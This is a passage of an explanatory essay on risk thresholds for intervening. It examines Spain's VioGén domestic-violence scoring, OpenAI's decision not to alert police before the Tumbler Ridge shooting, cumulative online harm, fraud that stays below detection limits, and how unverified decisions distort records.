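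When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the man has access to weapons and whether she is thinking of leaving him. Software called VioGén weights the answers and rates the risk that he will attack her again at one of five levels. The level largely determines what the police do next. The table combines details from The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

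| Risk level | Typical police response |
|---|---|
| Negligible or low | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium | Follow-up within 30 days |
| High | Follow-up within a week, sometimes an escort |
| Extreme | Protection around the clock |

Police ration protection because they can't guard everyone. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer had more than 100 victims to look after.

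Officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the software's result 95% of the time. Doctors, however, override most drug-interaction alerts. Effort may explain part of the difference, since dismissing an alert saves a doctor time, while raising a woman's risk level gives a busy officer more work.

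Officers would accept most scores if most scores were reasonable, so the 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the software's. That would show how often officers agree with the software on their own.

### Why most of the deaths came from the low-risk group

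The New York Times went through Spanish judicial reports from 2010 to 2022, which gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 as negligible or low risk.

The score seems to have had some predictive value, even though 55 of the 98 deaths came from the bottom two levels. Those levels held 83% of active cases in 2024, so about 81 of the deaths should have come from them if the score were unrelated to who would die.

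Spain's interior ministry, which runs VioGén, says that about 0.03% of the women who reported violence were later killed. Applying all three figures to 100,000 women gives a rough picture:

| Risk level | Women | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17,000 | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |

Women at the lower levels died at roughly a quarter of the rate of the others, but they accounted for more than half of the deaths because there were almost five times as many of them.

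A better score would reduce this problem, but it would have to be much better. For only one in ten deaths to occur among women at the lower levels, women at the higher levels would have to be about 44 times as likely to be killed as them, instead of about four times.

These figures are approximate because the 83% describes active cases in 2024, while the deaths go back to 2010. The share of women at the lower levels was probably larger for much of that time, because a revision in 2019 moved many women to higher levels. If the share was 90%, the death rate at the lower levels was about a seventh of the rate at the higher levels. Police protection may also have prevented some killings at the higher levels, in which case the score ranked women's risk more accurately than it appears from the deaths.

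Police therefore can't prevent most of these deaths by concentrating only on the women with the highest scores. They also couldn't guard 83,000 women around the clock to prevent at most 17 deaths. Any extra protection for the low-risk group has to require few enough resources per woman that police can give it to many women who will never need it.

A "low" risk is also low only relative to other cases. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. With 92,000 active cases, those rates imply that somewhere between 6,000 and 11,000 women at the two lowest levels would report further harm.

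### The ministry's defence and an outside audit

The ministry argues that the risk levels of homicide victims give a misleading picture of VioGén. Some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment, and others were killed by a different partner. The ministry also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007.

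The first two objections are fair, because a forecast about one man is little evidence about another, and a forecast from last year may be out of date. But the ministry could answer the question better than any journalist. It counted 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment but declined to disclose their risk levels. If the 98 women in the judicial reports are among them, the share rated negligible or low could be anywhere from 22% to 83%. At the top of that range, the score would have been useless for predicting deaths.

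VioGén may not have caused all of the fall in repeat attacks. Spain's specialist courts for these cases may have contributed, and women may now report less severe violence than they did in 2007. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told The New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear. He had earlier told AlgorithmWatch that it was among the best tools available. The two statements are compatible because the alternatives are often a paper checklist or one officer's instinct.

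The best published evidence on accuracy comes from the ministry's own researchers. In 2017 they found that VioGén scored between 0.66 and 0.80 at ranking cases by risk of repeat violence, where 0.5 is no better than chance. That accuracy is useful, but far from good enough to rule out danger to a woman.

Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered in 2018 to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. It didn't get permission, so it carried out an external audit using public records and interviews with survivors. It found that 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse, and that those in VioGén were rated at negligible or medium risk. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data.

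He is right that a study of victims alone can't measure how well the score works, because it leaves out the women who survived. But Eticas lacked the data because the ministry had not provided it. López-Ossorio told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women and compromise VioGén's procedures. Those risks justify controlling access carefully, which a confidential audit could have done.

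The ministry has changed the system several times. A document leaked in 2014 showed that 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker had been rated at low or non-specific risk. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation for the risk of a *lethal* attack, which can raise a woman's level automatically. This is the right kind of correction, because a forecast of any new violence can miss the factors that make violence deadly. The number of women rated at high risk almost doubled after this change, according to López-Ossorio, so officers also have nearly twice as many urgent cases.

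After a woman's death in February 2025, the BBC reported that the ministry would soon abolish the "negligible" level. Some victims' organisations had already argued that even a "low" rating makes no sense, because a man may become more dangerous when his partner reports him. Abolishing the level will protect women only if those who would have been rated "negligible" get more help.

### What the officers did not know

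Part of the problem is the information the software receives. Luz, a woman from southern Spain, told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her at low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. She knew some of the officers personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police noted in a report that she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams said nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death.

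Missing information like this particularly affects women who depend on a violent man for money or immigration status, because they have more to fear from answering fully. Their scores may be too low when their danger is high, and good calibration on average can hide these errors.

A form that records only "present" or "not present" makes this worse, because an unanswered question looks the same as an absent risk. If an officer leaves ten questions unanswered, a cautious system would report that the risk is unknown and request another interview. Some victims' groups want psychologists or other specialists to lead the questioning instead of police officers.

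### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

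On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local school before shooting herself.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

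The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says that the staff who disagreed saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm. If so, people looking at the same messages disagreed about whether the case met the company's existing standard, and the dissenting staff may not have wanted a different one. A verbal threshold like "credible" leaves more room for such disagreement than a number does.

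The word "imminent" caused a separate problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the rule, read strictly, would have excluded the case even if OpenAI had known that she would attack the following February. Imminence is a poor test for deciding whether anyone should look further into a teenager who keeps describing shootings, though it is a sensible one for deciding whether to send officers to a house immediately.

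OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would refer the same account today. In the letter, she still describes the aim as finding imminent and credible risks.

### The case for a high bar

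A company that reports too readily can also do serious harm. Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people constantly give chatbots violent text for innocent reasons, such as writing crime novels, playing out scenes from video games and venting their frustrations. An AI company usually has only the conversation to judge from, and Diab points out that health professionals struggle to assess threats even when they know a patient's history and whether the patient has access to weapons.

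An invented example shows how many innocent people a low bar could affect. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, five of them would go on to attack someone, and the police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about.

| Policy | Reports | Future attackers reported | Attacks prevented | Reports per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every banned user | 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 10,000 |
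| Report the 200 most worrying | 200 | 3 | 0.6 | about 330 |

Reporting everyone would send police to 9,995 people who were never going to attack anybody. Some of those visits would go badly, as the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee did. The visits would also take up officers' time, so the police might respond more slowly to the five real threats. Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said of Canada's options that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)).

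But the second row shows that a company has options between reporting everyone and reporting almost no one. If its reviewers can rank cases well, they can find more than half of the attackers with a fiftieth of the reports. Whether OpenAI's reviewers can do this is unknown.

Diab also fears that people will stop confiding in chatbots if a conversation can lead to a police report. This would be a loss for people working through violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. It could also make the forecasts less accurate, because people who do intend violence would have the strongest reason to keep quiet or use another service.

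His strongest evidence is that the police already knew the shooter. They had made several mental-health visits to the home, and had seized guns from the household but returned them after the owner petitioned. She had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. If officers with all that information did not prevent the attack, a report from a chatbot company might not have changed anything.

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios, the police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, and neither knew what the other knew. Each had a weaker forecast than they could have made together. Diab considers combining such information through a specialist body that would receive reports from companies and decide which to pass to the police. He doubts that this would solve the underlying problem, because the body would still depend on companies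 scanning private conversations and would still start from fragments of text. It could, however, ask the police what they already knew before anyone went to the user's home.

### The problem of hindsight

After the shooting, everyone could see which account mattered, but the reviewers could not see this in June 2025. In the invented example, 197 of the 200 most worrying users never attack anyone, so a reviewer who decides not to report one of them will be right 98.5% of the time, but the public hears only about the few mistakes.

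To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, we would need to compare the case with similar ones from the same months. We would need to know how many other users described shootings over several days, how often staff recommended calling the police, and what happened to the users OpenAI did not report. OpenAI has not published this information or the shooter's conversations, so outsiders also can't tell how alarming those conversations were.

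Pointing to hindsight doesn't completely excuse the decision, because some employees wanted to call the police before anyone knew what would happen. Their view is better evidence than an opinion formed afterwards, but it isn't conclusive, since they may also have recommended reporting many people who turned out to be harmless. Still, when a dozen people debate a case and some think lives are at risk, the company has good reason to ask for more information before closing it.

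Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The apology doesn't show whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because people can regret an outcome even if they judged the odds correctly.

Courts may have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter. By September 2026 the company faced 37 claims in California alleging that it was, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. An early lawsuit in British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT also helped her plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the cases there, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A few days later, the province's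 government filed its own suit in California.

Canada's federal government summoned OpenAI's executives in February and introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June. The bill would require companies to disclose how they decide when to notify the police, a provision that JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes as a direct response to the shooting. It does not include the duty to report threats that British Columbia had asked for. By 5 December a parliamentary committee had almost finished hearing witnesses, and it will consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).

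The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would also create a graduated response. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. A mistaken interruption does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so the threshold for interrupting can be much lower. However, a user who only describes violent scenarios may not count as expressing an intention.

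### One threshold, several decisions

When a score is below the threshold for one action, another action may still be worthwhile. In another invented example, a violent attack causes a loss of 1,000, and three measures prevent different shares of attacks. As in the wolf example, the threshold for each measure is its cost divided by the loss it prevents on average.

| Measure | Cost | Attacks prevented | Threshold |
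|---|---|---|---|
| Guard around the clock | 80 | 80% | 10% |
| Restraining order | 6 | 30% | 2% |
| Regular phone calls | 0.5 | 5% | 1% |

A woman with a 5% risk should not get a guard, but the restraining order and the calls are both worthwhile. If a judge concludes that she is safe because her risk is below the threshold for a guard, the woman loses the order as well.

Near Seville in 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. She went to court the next day with a black eye, and the judge refused her a restraining order, citing the VioGén score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the Spanish state for misjudging the danger and failing to protect her.

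But Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge who hears such cases in Malaga, told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants orders to women with a negligible or low score.

The score is meant to ration patrols, but a low one can also discourage people from enforcing a restraining order. Hemid's husband broke his order when he moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because of the low score.

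OpenAI's two main thresholds were for banning a user and for referring one to the police. The shooter met the first but not the second. The ban protected OpenAI's service from misuse but did not protect the people she might attack, and it removed the easiest way to notice whether she was becoming more dangerous. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released her name.

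### When there is time for a second look

The risk in a case changes after the first forecast, so a low score should expire. Police in Spain must reassess a case within 90 days of an attack. Hemid died after seven weeks, within that period. Lina, the woman in the BBC report, had a medium score and was due a follow-up within 30 days. She died in a fire at her home after about three weeks, and police arrested her former partner. A visit within a week, as for women at high risk, might have saved her, but nobody can know.

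Police can't visit every woman weekly, but they could reassess a case whenever something important changes. Hemid's husband gave the police new evidence about the danger when he moved nearby, without any extra interviews. Scheduled reassessments matter less if neighbours, schools and lawyers can easily report such events and somebody has to update the score when they do.

Old cases are also worth rechecking when the rules change. O'Leary wrote in late February 2026 that OpenAI had started working with experts on new referral criteria several months earlier, which suggests that the work began before the shooting. According to Diab, the company agreed only in March to recheck old cases under its new protocols. Had it rechecked them as soon as it had looser criteria, it might have found the banned account in time. The review would have covered a limited number of cases that staff had already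 read once.

Waiting for more information is dangerous when the harm develops quickly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It did not detect that a collision was likely until 1.2 seconds before impact.

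The car still did not brake. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. They had programmed a one-second delay, called *action suppression*, in which the software checked the hazard and the human driver could take over. The driver was looking at her phone. The car was moving at about 39 miles an hour and travelled 17 metres during that second.

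A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for hours because the money stays where it is, but the car's delay used up nearly all the time left before the crash. If the car had braked when the delay began, it might still have hit Herzberg, but at a lower speed. The investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, and also criticised Uber for managing the risks badly. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

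## Do many small harms add up to a large one?

A threshold for letting minor harms happen isn't wrong just because many harms fall below it. Suppose a bank's software gives each of a million unrelated £3 payments a 20% chance of fraud, and wrongly blocking an honest payment costs £4. Letting them all through would cost about 200,000 × £3, or £600,000. Blocking them all would cost about 800,000 × £4, or £3.2 million. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of payments, so that number doesn't change which choice is better.

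Judging each case alone fails when the cases are connected. The harm to one person can grow faster than the number of incidents, a single culprit can slightly harm very many people, and someone who knows the threshold can keep every act just below it.

### Many slight harms to one person

Suppose a teenager who sees *n* bleak posts in a day suffers *n*² units of harm, so one post does 1 unit, ten do 100 and a hundred do 10,000. Hiding a post does 20 units of harm, because she might have found it comforting. A system that judges each post as if it were the only one compares 1 with 20 and shows her all of them. But the tenth post adds 19 units of harm and the eleventh adds 21, so the system should show her ten and hide the rest.

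| Policy for 100 posts | Harm from posts shown | Cost of hiding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Show 10, hide 90 | 100 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Hide all 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The result depends on the invented curve. If every post did 1 unit of harm regardless of the others, showing all 100 would be best.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to Malay Mail (2023). That is about one post in eight, or 11 or 12 such posts a day.

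When the inquest ended in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), he wrote that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. He thought this material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

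The inquest did not separate the effect of quantity from the effect of the worst posts. Some posts showed graphic self-harm or romanticised it, and a platform could have removed those individually. The witnesses also disagreed about what was safe. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that a Meta executive defended posts the family said encouraged suicide, while Pinterest's witness admitted that its site was "not safe" when Molly used it.

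Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* recognises *cumulative harm*, which can arise when someone encounters one kind of content repeatedly or several kinds in combination. Ofcom, which enforces the act, concludes in its *Children's Register of Risks* that an isolated encounter with content that promotes depression may cause passing harm, but that repeated encounters can contribute to severe and potentially fatal mental health problems. In *Protecting children from harms online* (2025), Ofcom classed such content, along with content that shames particular body types, as harmful to children mainly because of its effect in high volumes.

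The evidence that volume causes the harm is limited. Researchers can't ethically show children large amounts of harmful material to test this, and a correlation may arise because depressed children look for depressing posts. Ofcom relied on correlations, interviews and expert observations. Google wanted a clearer link to harm, and Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, thought the test too permissive.

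Some of this content also helps people. In a study of 93 teenagers that Ofcom cites, 41% felt better and less alone after following content about depression, and 40% felt worse. Ofcom responded to such concerns by narrowing its category to posts that glamorise depression or discourage recovery, excluding realistic accounts of living with it.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity founded in Molly's memory, has tried to measure how many children see large amounts of such material. Its *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) reports a survey of 1,825 children aged 13 to 17 at 21 UK schools. In the previous week, 5% had seen content that encouraged suicide, and 22% of those, or roughly 1% of all the children surveyed, had seen it at least ten times on a single platform.

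Children who saw dangerous posts often saw milder ones too. In a charity's survey, 38% of children who had seen content promoting eating disorders had also, at least ten times, seen posts that made being slim look desirable. Few moderators would remove one such post on its own. The charity campaigns for stricter rules. Its survey relied on what children remembered, and it can't show that the volume of posts made anyone ill.

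### Slight harms to very many people

Now suppose that the million £3 payments all go to the same new online shop, which has a 20% chance of being a front for thieves. Then either all the payments are fraudulent or none are, so the bank faces one uncertainty instead of a million separate ones.

An investigation of the shop might cost £1,000. That is far too much to spend on a single payment, where the expected loss is 20% of £3, or 60p, but the expected loss across all million payments is £600,000, so the investigation is easily worthwhile. The total matters here because the bank can deal with all the payments by answering one question.

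In 2010 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against a fraud of this kind. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, so small that most customers either didn't notice them or didn't dispute them. Sears, in *Fee Scam By Fraudsters Went Unnoticed*, puts the total at $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards, and says customers noticed only 78,724 of the charges. Since most cards were charged just once, that is about 6% of the charges.

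This also makes the forecasts less accurate. If a bank learns which payments were fraudulent from customers' complaints, it will record the other 94% of frauds as honest payments. Software trained on those records will learn that such payments are safe, and its scores will look well calibrated when the bank checks them against the same records.

### Staying just below the line

Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny payment before they try a large one. Suppose a £1 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs £4. Looking at the £1 alone, the bank should block the payment only if the chance of fraud is above 80%. But if half of successful tests lead to a theft of £500, letting one through costs £251 on average. The threshold falls to 4 / 255, or under 2%, so the bank should block this payment. The usual calculation goes wrong because it counts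 the £1 test and omits the theft that may follow.

Many countries require banks to report large cash deposits, so some criminals hide the origin of their cash by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits. Suppose banks must report deposits of £10,000 or more, and in a normal month one bank receives 100 honest deposits and one criminal deposit just below that limit. Ten criminals then each split £90,000 into ten deposits of £9,000. Criminal deposits now make up 101 of the 201 just below the limit, so their share has risen from about 1% to about 50%. The limit caused this change, and a forecast based on last year's deposits would miss it.

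Fraudsters can also keep complaints below the limit that would trigger a response. The FTC alleged that defendants connected with the payment company Transact Pro spread sales across many merchant accounts, which reduced the number of disputed charges in each one and helped them avoid fraud monitoring.

On social networks, a similar pattern can arise without any plan to deceive. Zuckerberg described it in a November 2018 note, included in a file released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). He wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line for what it allowed, posts closer to the line got more engagement on average, even when people said afterwards that they disliked them. Facebook had found this in almost every category, including sexually suggestive photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

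People who want attention therefore have a reason to post as close to the line as they can. Zuckerberg argued that a stricter line would not solve this, because posts would gather just below the new one. He proposed showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line, so that going further would no longer bring more attention. He relied on Facebook's own research, and the note gives no figures for the effect. A post can be close to the line without being close to the threshold, since software may be certain that a suggestive photo is just within the rules. To apply this remedy, a platform must also predict how close a permitted post is to being forbidden.

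### Keeping a running total

A system can add up its scores over time instead of starting afresh with each case, but the usefulness of the total depends on which scores it adds together. In the American card fraud, a running total for each card would usually have contained one small charge. The thieves took payments through more than 100 merchant accounts, according to American Banker's *FTC Halts $10 Million International Micropayment Card Scam*, so each account would have received up to $95,000 on average. A total for each account would have been much more revealing, provided that somebody compared it with the shop's real business.

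A system that acts on running totals can punish people whose innocent actions happen to look slightly suspicious several times. Suppose a bank investigates any customer with five slightly suspicious payments in a year, and 1% of honest payments look slightly suspicious. An honest customer who makes 200 payments a year will have two that look suspicious on average, but about 5% of such customers will reach five by chance. Among a million of these customers, that is more than 50,000 innocent people. If there are also 1,000 fraudsters and the rule catches them all, about 2% of the investigations will find fraud.

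Honest customers who make many payments fare much worse. One who makes 600 a year has about a 70% chance of being investigated. The bank can judge customers by their *rate* of near-misses instead, as Meta could have done with its advertisers' strikes, but then a fraudster can hide bad payments among many ordinary ones. Near-misses also tend to repeat for the same innocent reason. A nurse who shops at 4 a.m. after her shifts may look odd every week, and the bank learns almost nothing from the fifth odd payment that it didn't learn from the first.

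Adding up small harms also requires more surveillance than judging each post alone, because the system has to keep a record of what each person has seen, including posts that are harmless on their own. A count of the posts about depression that a teenager has seen is close to a medical record. At a meeting in August 2024, the charity founded in Molly's memory urged platforms to look out for signs that a user's mental health was declining (Ofcom's *Note from expert roundtable on ‘depressive content’*). That might protect some children, but it would require platforms to monitor the mental health of all of them. Platforms that personalise their feeds already track what holds a child's attention, so they might need little new data, but using it to draw conclusions about the child's health would still be a further intrusion.

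### Limits and random checks

A platform can limit how much of one kind of content it recommends without removing any of it. In the earlier example, a limit of ten posts a day gives the best result, and everyone else can still see all 100. About six in ten of the children who told the Molly Rose Foundation about potentially harmful content had found it in feeds of suggested posts, which the platform's own software chooses.

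Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, preferred this approach to removing the content completely, because children need to share their experiences and find support. At the 2024 meeting, it also suggested using a message to ask people whether they want to stop once they have spent a long time on such posts. A message is easy to ignore, but it does little harm if the child is fine.

A limit applies equally to a child who finds comfort in other people's stories and a child who is getting worse because of them. It also usually covers only one platform, so a girl who sees nine posts on each of three apps has seen 27 without reaching a limit of ten on any of them.

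Random checks below the threshold are harder to evade because there is no safe level to stay under. If a bank examines 1% of the payments it would otherwise have ignored, a single fraud has a 1% chance of discovery, but a thief who makes 300 such payments has a 95% chance of having at least one discovered. Innocent customers bear most of the burden, because if one in 1,000 of the ignored payments is fraudulent, the bank has to examine 10,000 payments to find about ten frauds.

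### Thresholds that tighten as harm rises

A platform can also lower its threshold whenever total harm rises. This is justified under the formula if each harmful post has become more damaging, as a call for violence does during a riot. If harmful posts have only become more common, a calibrated score will already be higher, so lowering the threshold as well counts the increase twice.

An *adaptive threshold* also means that a platform may remove a post on Tuesday that it would have left up on Monday, because of what other people wrote. A hostile group could flood a platform with abuse to make it stricter with everyone else.

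*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, September 2026) compares fixed and adaptive thresholds in a simulated platform with 10,000 users who had different habits. The simulation was run ten times, for 100 steps each time. Each post had a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. In one scenario users behaved consistently, and in the other they became much more harmful for a while, as they might during a bitter election.

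The platform had three goals: an average harmfulness of 0.3, and as much posting and engagement as it would have had without moderation. The researchers squared the percentage by which the platform missed each goal, so a 50% fall in posting counted as 0.25. They then added up the results, plus a penalty for actions that were too harsh or too mild for the post.

The fixed rule removed every post above 0.7. The adaptive rule started from the same threshold but adjusted it to the platform's total harmfulness, lowering it to 0.6 when the total was 50% above its target and raising it to 0.8 when the total was 50% below.

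Other strategies could also warn users, show a post to fewer people or ban its author. The *proportional* strategy chose among these actions based only on how harmful the post was. Two more strategies came from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control. The *predictive* controller estimated how each action would affect the platform over the next 50 steps. The *PID* controller made similar estimates, but set the strength of its response based on how far the platform was from its goals, how long it had been off target and whether the gap was growing.

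| Strategy | Total loss, stable conditions | Total loss, surge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Adaptive threshold | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Proportional | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

The adaptive threshold was only 8% better than the fixed one in stable conditions and slightly worse in the surge, when it should have been most useful. Both rules met the harmfulness target by removing posts, but in the simulation, removals permanently reduced how much users posted. In stable conditions, doing nothing scored better than either rule.

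Using milder actions made much more difference than moving the threshold. In stable conditions, the predictive controller intervened 75% more often than the fixed rule but never banned anyone. The PID controller allowed slightly too much harm and preserved far more posting and engagement.

The two controllers had a built-in advantage, because Tessa and colleagues scored every strategy on the goals the controllers were designed to meet. The controllers also knew how users would respond on average to each action, which no real platform knows so precisely. The simulation made every effect permanent, so the ranking might change if people recovered from a removal after a few weeks. The simulation also gave each strategy the exact harmfulness of every post, and its users never tried to find the threshold.

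## How can anyone tell whether not intervening was right?

Outside simulations, organisations often never learn whether a case was harmful, partly because their own decisions prevent them from finding out. A bank that blocks a payment doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent. A platform that leaves up a post without reviewing it may never learn that the post broke a rule. A doctor who treats a patient can't observe what would have happened without the treatment.

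*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. A *label* is a recorded outcome, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", and labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determine which cases have one. For example, American judges find out whether a defendant will return to court only if they release him on bail. Judges choose whom to release based on who seems safe, so the released defendants are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evidence comes from the system people want to improve.

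To judge whether holding back was right, an organisation needs to know how much harm happened in the cases it left alone and how much of that harm an intervention would have prevented. Audits can measure the harm, but finding out how much was preventable often requires an experiment.

### How decisions distort the records

Suppose a bank's customers make 1,000 payments from new phones, and 200 are fraudulent. The bank blocks 250, including 150 of the frauds, and lets through the other 750, including 50 frauds. It then retrains its software on its records, but it doesn't know which of the blocked payments were legitimate.

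| How the bank treats blocked payments | Payments in the records | Recorded frauds | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 750 | 50 | 6.7% |
| Records them all as fraud | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Knows the truth | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the bank leaves out the blocked payments, new phones look a third as risky as they are. Software with a 10% threshold that judged payments only by the phone would then let through every payment from a new phone. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, its 100 false alarms count as evidence that new phones are dangerous. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates fraud software that retrains on its own verdicts in this way, and finds that the false alarm rates in such records can differ from the real rates.

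*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) presents unusually good evidence of the problem from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of the randomly approved loans went bad.

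Selection can't explain the whole gap. Monedo normally accepted about 69% of applicants, so even if every rejected applicant had failed to repay, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. The random loans must have differed in some other way too, perhaps because Monedo made them at a different time. But a simulation without this complication also showed a large distortion. When the simulated lender tested its model only on people it had accepted, it expected 1.4% of its new loans to go bad, but about 21% did.

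Kozodoi and colleagues also tried to correct such estimates by using existing scores to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in a model's estimated ranking score from 0.12 to 0.01. They could confirm this improvement only because Monedo had made the random loans.

### Checking a random sample of the cases left alone

The simplest check is to have people examine a random sample of cases from below the threshold. This estimates how much harm the system let through, provided the examiners can recognise it. They can usually recognise an insult, but they may not be able to tell whether a pupil's joke was a real plan.

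Estimating the rate of rare harms requires very large samples. If a school checks 3,000 ignored messages and finds no real threats, the true rate may still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a random sample of 3,000 would contain no threats about 5% of the time. When a sample contains no harms, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the sample size.

| True rate of harm | Sample with a 95% chance of including at least one | Sample that estimates the rate to within about a fifth |
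|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |

Even Facebook struggled to collect samples this large. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* that the company could label only about 1,000 items a day for each group of rules. For some groups, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the items left up broke the rules, so on many days reviewers found no violations. The company could combine up to 30 days of labels, or about 30,000 items, but a longer period might have hidden a sudden rise. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 items still has a 74% chance of containing no violations.

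Facebook therefore reported an upper limit that the true rate of these rare violations was unlikely to exceed. This is more honest than reporting zero, but the limit can fall simply because the company has labelled more posts.

An audit must not become a reason to leave someone in danger. If an examiner finds a credible suicide threat, she has to act on it, even though she then can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Random audits of private messages are also hard to justify, because almost everyone whose messages an examiner reads has done nothing wrong.

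### Counting what people saw

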